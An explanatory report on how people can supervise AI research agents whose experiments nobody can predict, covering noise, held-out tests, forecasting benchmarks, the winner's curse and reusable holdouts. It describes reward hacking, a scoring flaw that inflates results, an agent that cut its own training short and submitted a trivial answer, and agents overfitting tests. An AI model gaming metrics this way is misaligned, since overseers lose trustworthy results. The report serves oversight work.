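# Supervising experiments run by AI when nobody can predict the results

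## How AI-run experiments work and where a person can check them

An AI research agent is an AI model with tools, such as a code editor and access to processors, that plans, codes, runs and interprets experiments with little or no human help. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the system choose its own next action in at least one stage of research, which excludes a chatbot that a person prompts step by step. Many of these agents work on machine learning, where a whole experiment can run on a computer. Their work is called automated alignment research when it aims to make AI systems behave as people intend.

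A person or team, the supervisor, must still answer for what the agent does and for what people conclude from its results. In machine learning, neither experts nor models can reliably predict an experiment's result, so the supervisor often has no expected result to compare with the actual one.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a company has a small chatbot that gives in too easily. It correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but when the user insists on Sydney, it apologises and agrees. The company assigns an AI research agent to work on the problem.

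The agent needs a metric, a number it will use to score each experiment. The company writes 1,000 questions that the chatbot answers correctly, and a script that objects to every answer. The metric is the share of questions on which the chatbot keeps its correct answer after the objection. At the start, that share is 62%.

The agent first reads the experiment log, which records everything that agents have already run on this problem, including code, outputs and failed attempts. One earlier attempt added examples of polite disagreement to the chatbot's training data and raised the score to 66%. Another trained the chatbot for longer, which made no difference. The agent proposes an odder change. It will add 2,000 worked arithmetic problems to the training data, on the theory that practice with definite answers will teach the chatbot to stick to an answer. It writes the code, trains a new copy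 of the chatbot for forty minutes and runs the scoring script on that copy, which scores 71%. The agent posts the finding where other agents can read it, then doubles the number of arithmetic problems for its next attempt.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the company's Claude model each had a workspace and access to a shared forum, code storage and a remote server that returned a score for every idea.

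Hill-climbing means changing a method repeatedly and keeping whatever raises the metric. Much of its appeal is that it works without anyone knowing why a change helps, but it can fail in some well-known ways.

One is chance, because every training run has random elements, such as the order in which the model sees its examples. A number called the random seed sets them. Three more runs of the arithmetic experiment with other seeds might give 68%, 70% and 73%. The choice of test questions also adds noise. For a score *p* on *n* independent questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), which is about 1.4 percentage points for 71% on 1,000 questions. A gain of one or two points on this test could therefore be due to chance.

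Another is that the agent gradually fits its method to those particular 1,000 questions. The usual guard against this is a held-out test, which consists of data or tasks that the supervisor hides from the agent and uses only to check a finished result. Here it might be another 1,000 questions about law and medicine, stored on a server that the agent can't read.

The third is reward hacking, raising the metric in a way that defeats its purpose. The agent could train the chatbot never to change an answer. The score would rise to nearly 100%, but the chatbot would be useless whenever the user was right. The held-out questions would not reveal this, because the user is wrong in all of them too.

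So far the agent has done only exploratory work, which means looking for a pattern. Confirmatory work tests a claim that somebody stated before seeing the data. For example, the company might write down that the arithmetic problems will raise the score by at least five points on fresh questions, averaged over ten seeds, and only then run the test. A result of 71% is weaker evidence if it is the best of forty attempts than if it is the outcome of one such test.

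All of this assumes a crisp task, one where a person or program can clearly check whether the work succeeded. Here, they can check whether the chatbot gave way. On a fuzzy task, reasonable experts may disagree about whether the work succeeded, as they might if the company had asked for disagreement that users find tactful. Anthropic deliberately chose a crisp problem for its agents and noted that alignment research often involves fuzzier ones.

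### How much of this agents do now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents had done less work than the people. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on, through design, building, running and analysis, to communicating the findings. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that output, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

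Over the preceding six months, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and counted only tasks whose actual outcomes it could determine. The figures therefore describe the work that is easier to check, and the rest may well need more intervention.

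The agents need less human help on shorter tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They were good at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

Google DeepMind's position is similar, though its public statements seem hard to reconcile. *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the lab's AI research, though some components of the work were becoming automated while humans remained involved. A month later, in an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads development of the lab's Gemini models, said AI's help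 in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Faisal's *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (2026) reports that he also said agents now control part of the lab's computing budget and decide which experiments to run with it. The lab has not said how large that part is.

These statements are compatible, because agents can speed up some steps a great deal while the supply of processors, or of human judgement, sets the overall pace. OpenAI expects that the hardest tasks to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

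### Approving the plan, watching the run, judging the result

A supervisor can check an experiment before it starts, while it runs or after it ends. These checks call for different knowledge.

A supervisor can approve a plan without predicting the result, but has to know what the experiment is for. The supervisor checks whether the metric measures what the company wants, whether any possible result would change anyone's mind, and whether the experiment is safe to run and worth the money. In the chatbot example, a careful supervisor would notice before any training that the user is wrong in all 1,000 questions, and would prevent the hack described above by adding some in which the user is right.

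Supervisors can't use approval to select the experiments that will succeed. A supervisor who allowed only the experiments she expected to work would probably have turned down the arithmetic problems. Anthropic also found that a prescribed workflow badly hurt its agents' progress, because they did better when they could run small trials first and adapt. So approval works best when it covers the question, the metric and the limits on what the agent may access or change, and leaves the choice of method fairly open.

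Watching the run takes more technical knowledge, because the observer has to know what a healthy run looks like. The training loss, a running measure of the model's error, normally falls quickly and then slowly, and a sudden jump often means a bug. The observer also has to read the agent's code well enough to notice if the code opens the file with the test questions. Both skills are common among machine-learning researchers, but time is scarcer. At 3.1 agent-days for every human day, a research staff that did nothing but watch at the agents' own pace would see about a third of the work.

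Agents can do some of the monitoring, and they are already good at checking training runs. The supervisor then depends on the monitoring agent as well as the one running the experiment. Even constant monitoring won't necessarily reveal that an experiment was badly conceived, because such an experiment can still run perfectly. The loss curve for the arithmetic run, for example, would look the same whether or not the scoring script worked.

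Judging the result is the most demanding part of supervision, because the supervisor needs to know how many other attempts the agent made, how much the score varies from seed to seed, what else changed along with the arithmetic problems, and what other explanations would predict the same number. Little of this is visible in the number itself. Most of the burden of supervision also falls at this stage, since nobody can approve experiments based on forecasts of their results or watch everything the agent does. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders. Anthropic likewise expects that the bottleneck in alignment research could move from having ideas to evaluating them.

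### What a proof has that an experiment lacks

In mathematics, people can rely on an AI system's proof even if no human foresaw the argument, because proof assistants such as Lean, Coq and Isabelle can check it. This works even if the proof is very ugly and thousands of lines long. Someone states the theorem in a formal language, the AI system writes the proof in the same language, and the proof assistant checks that every step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. If any step fails, the proof assistant rejects the proof. A person still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but that statement may be only a page long even when the proof is as long as a book.

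A computer can also confirm that an experiment's code, run with the same data and seed, gives 71%. But the company wants to know whether arithmetic problems make the chatbot stand by right answers, and that is a claim about other seeds, other questions and real users who don't follow a script. A proof assistant can't check this claim because no list of permitted steps leads to it from the 71% result.

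The size of this gap depends on the task. FunSearch, a system in which a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs and scores them, has produced mathematical advances. In such a search, the program is the discovery, and the claim is little more than the program's score. The gap is wider when the score is a proxy for a general property, such as honesty or resistance to pressure. Alignment research mostly studies properties of this kind.

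Running experiments in the physical world helps, but it doesn't guarantee that an AI's results are correct. Ding and colleagues cite A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds and later faced scrutiny over how it had identified them. They also cite ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that the language model GPT-4, acting as judge, could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones. Another model's opinion is easy to get, but it is far from proof that a result is correct.

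Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems to see what an outsider could check. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Nine of the systems ran the whole loop from result to next experiment without human help. Only one of the nine, CAMEO, had an externally validated check within that loop. CAMEO tested its ideas against physical measurements, and it dates from 2020, before the current language-model agents. The sample is small, and the survey's coders agreed less about autonomy than about which materials developers had released, so the figure for released records is more reliable than the one for autonomous loops.

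The supervisor has a score that nobody predicted, from a process that nobody watched in full. She has to decide what claim, if any, the score supports, and no program can certify that the claim follows from the score.

### Three kinds of ignorance

"Nobody understands this result" can mean several things, and they call for different remedies.

Nobody knows the outcome of an experiment before it runs. This is normal in research, and running the experiment resolves the uncertainty. The main drawback of not knowing is effort wasted on experiments that lead nowhere, but it also makes errors harder to notice. A surveyor who adds up the angles of a triangular field and gets 190 degrees knows at once that something is wrong with the measurement, because the total should be 180. A supervisor who sees a result of 71% has no such figure to compare it with, and can't tell whether 64% would have been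 more believable or 80% less.

After the run, nobody may know why the outcome occurred. Perhaps the arithmetic problems taught the chatbot to hold on to an answer, or perhaps any 2,000 extra examples would have diluted the apologetic conversations in its training data. An experiment can separate these explanations by replacing the arithmetic with 2,000 cooking recipes and training again. If the score rises just as much, the gain didn't depend on the arithmetic. Keeping the change for its score alone, without testing why it works, may be tolerable for one chatbot whose behaviour the company can go on observing. The score alone is a much poorer basis for using the same training on a larger model, because nobody can say which conditions the gain depends on.

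It may also be unclear whether the experiment measured the outcome properly. Suppose the scoring script counts the chatbot as standing firm whenever the right answer appears anywhere in its reply. Arithmetic practice has given the chatbot a habit of restating the whole problem, so when it gives in to a user, it now says that the capital is Sydney and not Canberra. The script finds "Canberra" and records a success, even though the chatbot gives in as often as it did before.

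Neither more seeds nor the held-out questions would reveal this fault, because the same script scores all the answers. The recipe experiment would also mislead the supervisor. Training on recipes wouldn't teach the chatbot to restate the problem, so its score would stay low, and she would conclude that arithmetic had caused the improvement, even though the chatbot hadn't improved. If she had correctly predicted a score of about 70%, the match would have made matters worse by giving her a reason to stop looking. She could find the fault by reading fifty of the chatbot's replies, which would take perhaps ten minutes.

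## How well anyone can predict an experiment's outcome

Researchers can test how well people or models predict machine-learning experiments by asking them to forecast known results that are hidden from them. In 2025, experts and models without special training generally could not do this reliably. By late 2026, the best models forecast much better than chance, so the claim that nobody can reliably predict results had become too strong. These models still make errors large enough that somebody has to run the experiment.

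### Experts and models in 2025

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for predicting the results of AI experiments. Each item described two competing ideas, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its own rules. The forecaster had to say which did better on a given set of tests, so guessing would be right half the time. The ideas and results came from conference papers. In every pair used for testing, at least one idea had appeared after the main model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorized the answer.

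For the human comparison, Wen and colleagues chose 45 pairs from natural-language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and recruited 25 NLP researchers. Five of them forecast each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority answer was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Even the best forecaster on each topic, whom Wen and colleagues picked after seeing the scores, got only 60%. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, little more than the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins, so they probably had very little basis for their forecasts.

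Off-the-shelf models did no better than chance on the full set of 1,585 pairs, even when they could search earlier papers. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%. After Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs with known winners, its accuracy rose to 77%. On the 45 pairs that the experts had seen, the trained system got 29 right, or 64.4%.

A difference of seven pairs is weak evidence that the system beats experts, and these pairs were harder than average, since the system's accuracy was lower on them. The 77% accuracy is much more reliable. It means that earlier papers contain information about which new ideas will work, and that a model can learn to use it. The untrained models' scores may also slightly understate their ability, because Wen and colleagues asked them about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked them wrong if the answer changed.

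### Forecasting the score

Someone may be able to predict which of two ideas will do better without knowing by how much. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict the numerical result. They used eight old contests from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds in photographs or predicting taxi fares. Three models proposed changes to a working program, made them, and trained the result. For half of the 288 ideas, the researchers asked for a plausible change that would make the score worse, so that the data would include many unsuccessful ideas. Some runs failed, leaving 269 ideas.

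Bansal and colleagues then gave five models the program, its current score, the proposed change and the new code, and had them predict the new score. They measured success mainly by *R*², here the share of the variation in the forecasts that the actual outcomes explain. *R*² would be about 0 for random guessing and 1 for forecasts that tracked the outcomes perfectly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 0.49. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0.38, and Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, scored 0.13.

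If forecasts and outcomes both follow bell curves, the average gain from the idea with the highest forecast is √*R*² times the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. For Opus 5.5 that is √0.49, or 70%, which makes its forecasts quite useful for deciding what to run first.

Opus 5.5 also correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and Kimi K3 did so for 69%. All five models underestimated the size of large changes. When an idea moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically forecast a move of about 1.2. Its accuracy varied between tasks, with an *R*² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments and 0.39 for dog breeds.

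The 82% probably overstates how well the models would predict results in ordinary hill-climbing. Half the ideas here were supposed to fail, and a good forecaster can often recognise those, whereas a hill-climbing agent intends every proposal to help. On the other hand, Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so part of the variation that Opus 5.5 missed must be chance, which no forecaster could have predicted.

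*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested forecasts made in the middle of a project, which is closer to a supervisor's situation. It used 1,173 experiments from 120 research runs on four tasks, some by models and some by people. The forecaster read the descriptions and scores of the earlier experiments and a description of the next one, then predicted its score.

A miss of two points is serious if scores usually move by one point and trivial if they usually move by twenty. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore divided each error by the typical step so far in that run:

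scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| ÷ average size of the earlier steps

Suppose the experiments in a run have scored 60, 64 and 62. The score changed by 4 points and then by 2, an average of 3. If the forecast for the next experiment is 65 and the experiment scores 66.5, the scaled error is 1.5 ÷ 3, or 0.5. Jaffe and Sherburn capped each scaled error at 2 so that a few very large errors would not dominate the average. They then averaged the errors within each task, and averaged those results across tasks.

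Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with two naive baselines that ignore the description of the experiment. Predicting that the run's last score will repeat gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting its best score so far gives 0.561. The researchers also ran 24 of the experiments nine times each with fresh random seeds, and estimated that chance would give even a perfect forecaster an average error of at least 0.211. Models have closed half the gap between the last-score baseline and this floor, which implies an error of about 0.41. Measured from the better baseline, they have closed a little over two-fifths of the gap.

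Specialised training also helps models predict a program's output. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on records of 497,056 programs that agents had run. The model reads a new program and predicts its output, including error messages and the final score. On 1,700 programs it had not seen, its predictions matched the real output 77.9% of the time, as judged by another model, compared with 41.1% for the better of two much larger models without this training.

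MLE-World predicted a new program's score to within 5% of the real one in 78.1% of cases. Much of that accuracy comes from familiarity with the tasks, because a baseline that copied a common result for the same task from old records managed 55.2%. The new programs all addressed the same 17 tasks as the training data, so the test measures how well a model can forecast another variation on a problem it knows. Ko and colleagues don't rely on the forecasts for the results that matter most, and their system actually runs any program whose predicted score would be a new record.

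A supervisor can therefore expect decent forecasts late in a long project on a familiar problem, and much worse ones at the start of a project on an unfamiliar problem. No study here tested how well experts forecast scores, so the evidence on people still comes mostly from the 45 pairs from 2025.

### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

A researcher can choose an informative experiment without being able to predict its result, just as a doctor can order a useful blood test without knowing how it will come out. The main part of TasteVal measured how well models choose experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model or a human expert decided which experiments to run, and the same coding agent did all the programming. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one processor.

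Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, equivalent to needing about 17 hours to match what the expert reached in 40. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even its lower end is above the expert baseline.

An agent can manage this with mediocre forecasts because it learns from each result and adjusts, but it needs a clear signal to do so. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method and the scores on four of the tasks, the efficiency of two earlier Claude models fell by half or slightly more, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

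A supervisor also shouldn't assume that an agent with a good record of choosing experiments can tell which of its improvements are real. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, the second most efficient model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

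Judging whether a proposal is worth pursuing is a different task, because a proposal can be likely to work and still not matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgment on AI safety research. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The task is to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree 77% of the time.

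These percentages measure agreement with researchers, and nobody ran the proposals to see who was right. Given how experts did on the 45 NLP pairs, a model that disagrees with them may still be right about what would work. Experts may be better judges of whether a question is important, which no experiment would settle.

The 77% also comes from unusually clear cases. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where the researchers felt strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions and without these filters. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *TASTE* doubted that either side had enough resources to give a considered opinion. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

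### Screening a hundred proposals

Suppose the company whose chatbot gives in too easily receives 100 proposals from its agent, 10 of which would work. A reviewer approves the ones she expects to succeed. Her predictions are right 60% of the time, both for proposals that would work and for those that wouldn't.

She approves 6 of the 10 good proposals and 36 of the 90 bad ones. The company runs these 42 experiments, and 6 work. Her review raises the success rate from 10% to 14%, but she also rejects 4 of the 10 improvements that the agent had found.

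In general, if a share *g* of the proposals are good and the reviewer is right with probability *a*, the share of approved proposals that work is *ag* ÷ (*ag* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *g*)). Better reviewers do considerably better, but when good proposals are rare, a lot of bad ones still get through:

| Reviewer is right | Good proposals lost (of 10) | Bad proposals approved (of 90) | Approved proposals that work |
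|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 4 | 36 | 14% |
| 80% of the time | 2 | 18 | 31% |
| 90% of the time | 1 | 9 | 50% |

The reviewer's overall accuracy can be misleading here. Someone who rejected all 100 proposals without reading them would be right 90% of the time.

Screening works better when more of the proposals are good. If half of them would work, the 60% reviewer raises the success rate from 50% to 60%. The proportion that would work depends on the agent and the problem. In the Kaggle study, 88% of the ideas that Fable 5.1 offered as improvements improved the score, compared with 52% of Kimi K3's. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested proposals for training language models from scratch. In its main group of tasks, 52.5% of the proposals from GPT-6-sol, a leading general-purpose model, made the result worse than the starting recipe.

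Whether to screen at all depends on how much computing time a run takes. The reviewer avoided 58 experiments of forty minutes each, which saved about 39 hours of training. That is a small saving for losing four of the ten improvements. Lin and colleagues give an example of a fairly small language model that takes about 45 processor-hours to train. Skipping 58 runs of that size would save about 2,600 processor-hours, and screening begins to look sensible.

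The company could also use the same forecasts to order the queue, running the most promising proposals first and continuing down the list until the budget ran out. A wrong forecast would then delay a good idea but not necessarily prevent it from being tested. Bansal and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, concluding that forecasts can help prioritise experiments but can't replace running them.

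The four lost proposals will tend to be the odd-looking ones, like the arithmetic problems. Human direction doesn't reliably help the agents either. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that starting their research agents from experienced researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

### If forecasts keep improving

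One objection is that this will soon be out of date. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of the gap between the last-score baseline and the unavoidable error by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. A supervisor with forecasts that good would usually know when a result looked wrong.

The trend is real, but there is reason for some caution about the date. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted a curve that must eventually level off at the unavoidable error, so they assumed that models will reach that level and estimated only when. The experiments were also fairly conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the submissions that models entered as their official results, and it found none with a component new to the literature. Forecasts of a novel experiment could be much worse.

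Better forecasts also change which experiments people run. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can accurately predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment, and can use the computing budget for something uncertain. If an experiment can either succeed or fail, and the forecaster gives success a probability *p*, the expected information from running it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits. That is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and only 0.29 bits when *p* is 95%. As forecasting improves, sensible agents will skip more of the predictable experiments, so the supervisor will still mostly see results that nobody could predict.

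A final safety test is worth running even if everyone expects it to pass, because a rare failure would matter so much. But when an agent is exploring, an experiment whose result is easy to predict is usually the least worth running.

Forecasts can also get worse when agents optimise against them. Lin and colleagues trained a language model to propose improvements and rewarded it according to the gains that a second model predicted, since running every proposal would have cost millions of dollars. This kind of training favours proposals that the second model overrates. When the second model had only a fixed set of past results to work from, its rankings eventually became worse than random. Lin and colleagues reduced the problem by regularly running some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and giving the second model the measured results.

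A supervisor who uses a forecaster to select experiments should therefore keep checking its accuracy on the experiments it selects. Its accuracy on an ordinary sample may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the selected ones.

### Where a surprise tells the supervisor to look

Even a mediocre forecast helps a supervisor who can't examine every result. If she notes a forecast and a plausible range before each run, she can later sort the results by how far they fell outside the range and check the most surprising ones first, because errors are more common among them.

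Suppose that 50 of an agent's 1,000 runs contain a serious fault, such as a broken scoring script. Suppose also that a faulty run gives a wildly unexpected score one time in five, and a sound run does so one time in a hundred. A supervisor will see about 20 wild scores, 10 of them from faulty runs, so she has an even chance of finding a fault if she investigates one. Her chance is about 4% if she investigates one of the other 980 results.

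The other half of the wild scores are real, and some may be the most valuable results the agent has produced. So the supervisor should investigate a surprising result rather than discard it for being surprising. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) expects that once agents take over raising scores, human researchers will have more time for jobs such as interpreting surprising results. The supervisor also needs to check some ordinary results at random, because 40 of the 50 faulty runs in this example looked normal.

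Some surprises in the Kaggle study came from the ideas themselves and others from faulty runs. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same ideas separately, and 58 of 66 ideas got nearly the same score both times. In some of the exceptions, one model had set its own time limit, stopped the training early and submitted a trivial answer, so its low score was not evidence about the idea.

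The dog-breed task produced a more promising surprise. Asked for a change that would lower the score, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps a classifier's weights small. Opus 5.5 agreed and forecast a fall of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00. This may be a small discovery about how to start training on that task, or it may be luck, since the experiment ran only once. Repeating it with a few more seeds would help to settle which.

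Another result shows that an accurate forecast can fail to warn a supervisor about a flawed experiment. In one contest, programs predict whether a stranger on the internet will grant someone's request for a free pizza. Fable 5.1 suggested telling the program whether the data named the person who gave the pizza. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 had forecast a rise of 2.96, so a supervisor relying on it would have had no reason for suspicion. Kimi K3, a much worse forecaster overall, had predicted a fall of 0.54, and that error would have given her a reason to investigate. She would have found that a named giver more or less reveals the answer, and that a newly posted request doesn't have a giver yet.

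## Why the best of many results misleads

An agent that runs 150 experiments will usually report the one with the highest score. That score tends to be too high, even if the agent made no mistakes and every number in its log is correct.

A method's measured score is its true score, the average it would get over endless seeds and test questions, plus an error that can be positive or negative. The error averages zero if the agent picks a method before seeing any scores, but it is usually positive if the agent picks the method with the highest score, because good luck helped that method come first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

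### The best of 150 equal methods

Suppose the agent tries 150 changes to the chatbot's training, and each gives a true score of 66%. The errors in the measured scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. Any one change has only a 2.3% chance of scoring above 70%, but the chance that at least one of the 150 does so is 1 − 0.977¹⁵⁰, or about 97%.

The same reasoning gives the winner's likely score. If Φ(*t*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *t* standard deviations, the chance that all *n* errors fall below *t* is Φ(*t*)ⁿ. For 150 methods, that chance reaches one half at about *t* = 2.6. The winner's average error is slightly higher, at 2.65 standard deviations, or 5.3 points. So the agent will probably announce a method that scores about 71%, as the arithmetic problems did, although it is no better than the other 149.

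| Equal methods tried | Winner's average error, in standard deviations | In points, if the noise is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts, *n*, and never exceeds √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations. Ten attempts produce nearly half as much inflation as a thousand. A supervisor therefore needs to know whether the agent made one attempt or a hundred, but can worry less about whether it made 150 or 1,000. A count of 150 is realistic, since Chen and colleagues caution that the best result in their August 2026 study was selected from roughly 150 methods.

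Real projects contain both good and bad methods, which makes the bias smaller. If the true scores vary between methods with standard deviation *τ* and the errors have standard deviation *σ*, the real share of the winner's lead over the average method is *τ*² ÷ (*τ*² + *σ*²). With errors of 2 points and true differences of 4 points, that share is 80%. With true differences of 1 point, it is 20%. Late in a project, when the agent is choosing among small refinements of one good method, the true differences shrink while the errors stay the same size, so luck accounts for more of each new record.

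An inflated score doesn't necessarily lead to a bad choice. If every method has had the same number of runs, the top scorer is still the best bet. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes cases where only the choice matters from cases where the size of the gain also matters. The company needs to know the size of the gain if the new method costs more to run or if a score has to meet a safety threshold.

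*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect with GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions and keeps the versions that score well. When GEPA chose among versions using only 16 test items, the winner appeared to gain 25 points on each of two tasks. On 600 other items, the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. When GEPA used 256 items, the apparent gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points and the real ones 0.8 and 1.9. The larger test made the reported gains much more accurate, but the real gains did not differ significantly between the two test sizes.

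### Running the winner again

The simplest correction is to train the winning method again with new seeds and use only the new scores. Nobody chose the method because of those scores, so luck with the new seeds averages out to zero. If seeds cause all the noise, the mean of five new runs in the example would be somewhere near 66%, with a standard deviation of 2 ÷ √5, or 0.9 points. The supervisor has to leave the original 71% out of the mean, because including it would keep a sixth of the inflation, or about 0.9 points.

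Rerunning the ten best methods and picking the one with the highest new mean repeats the same bias on a smaller scale. If all ten are equally good, the 
new winner's mean will overstate its true performance by 1.54 × 0.9, or about 1.4 points, on average. The figure the company relies on should come from runs that were not used to choose the method.

New seeds don't remove luck with the test questions. In the chatbot example, sampling 1,000 questions adds about 1.4 points of noise. If the seeds add another 1.4, the total is 2, because the squares of the two add up. Half of the winner's 5.3 points then comes from the seeds and half from the questions, so the winner would still look about 2.6 points too good after any number of new seeds on the old questions. This remaining bias is smaller if the methods resemble one another, because the same questions then raise all their scores, but only new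 questions can remove it.

The tests needed also depend on what the company plans to use. One seed may produce a copy of the chatbot that really is better than the others. If the company plans to release that copy, testing it on new questions is enough. If it wants to know whether arithmetic problems help, so that it can use them again on another model, it also needs new seeds.

### Every score gives something away

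The calculation above assumes that somebody fixed all 150 methods in advance. A hill-climbing agent chooses each method after seeing how the earlier ones scored, and those scores carry information about the test set. This adaptive reuse can inflate the best score more than picking the best from a fixed list does.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme case. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits many sheets of random answers to a yes-or-no test, keeps the sheets that score above 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote among them. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 500 random sheets and 1,000 questions, the combined sheet would score about 65% on that test.

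An honest analyst can get the same kind of result. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated such an analyst in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example had 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by a coin toss. The analyst found measurements that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those that also did so in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It was right more than 63% of the time on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. The held-out data could no longer test the classifier because the analyst had used them to build it, even though checking each measurement against them looks like good practice.

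Dwork and colleagues also offer a way to limit the bias, which is to restrict how much information the agent gets from the test set. If everything it has learned from the test set fits into *k* bits, there are at most 2ᵏ final methods it could have chosen, so the bias is no larger than from picking the best of 2ᵏ methods fixed in advance. Choosing from 150 fixed methods corresponds to about 7 bits. A score on 1,000 questions can take 1,001 values, so it carries up to 10 bits, and 15 scores could carry 150. With 150 bits, the √(2 ln *n*) limit allows luck with the questions alone to inflate the result by up to about 20 points. A real agent would use the information far less efficiently, but the amount each answer reveals matters as well as the number of answers.

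In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent overfitted in this way while looking for a method to estimate a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from only 32 of them. The agent had results from six models, and after each attempt it saw only its average error on those six. Over 34 candidate methods, that error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model that the researchers had held out, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. Six models are a very small test set and one more is a weak check, but none of the improvement carried over to the seventh.

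*AIRA_2* (2026) cites a larger set of experiments on Kaggle contests, in which agents chose their final entry by the validation score that had guided their search. Choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of entries winning medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That probably overstates the loss from using validation scores, because the highest test score also partly reflects luck.

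### Giving the agent less to learn from

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, in which a program controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst, here an AI agent, submits a method, and the program scores it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two scores are close, say within 4 points, the program returns the training score. The agent could have calculated that score itself, so it learns only that the two roughly agree. If the scores are further apart, the program returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores.

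The program guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen distance of the truth, however the analyst picks the methods. The number of answers can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the analyst doesn't overfit too often. In the coin-toss simulation, the program prevented the false 63%.

The drawbacks are vaguer answers, a budget that can run out and the need for an enormous amount of data. Taken literally, the theorem requires about 58 million held-out examples to keep 150 answers within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. The simulation by Dwork and colleagues worked with 10,000 examples, but it used much looser settings that no proof supports.

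The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for machine-learning competitions, is simpler. The server reveals a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. If the record is 71% and the margin is 2 points, a method that scores 72.5% gets the reply "71%", and so does one that scores 40%. Because each new record must be at least 2 points higher, the record can rise at most 50 times, which limits what the agent can learn about the questions.

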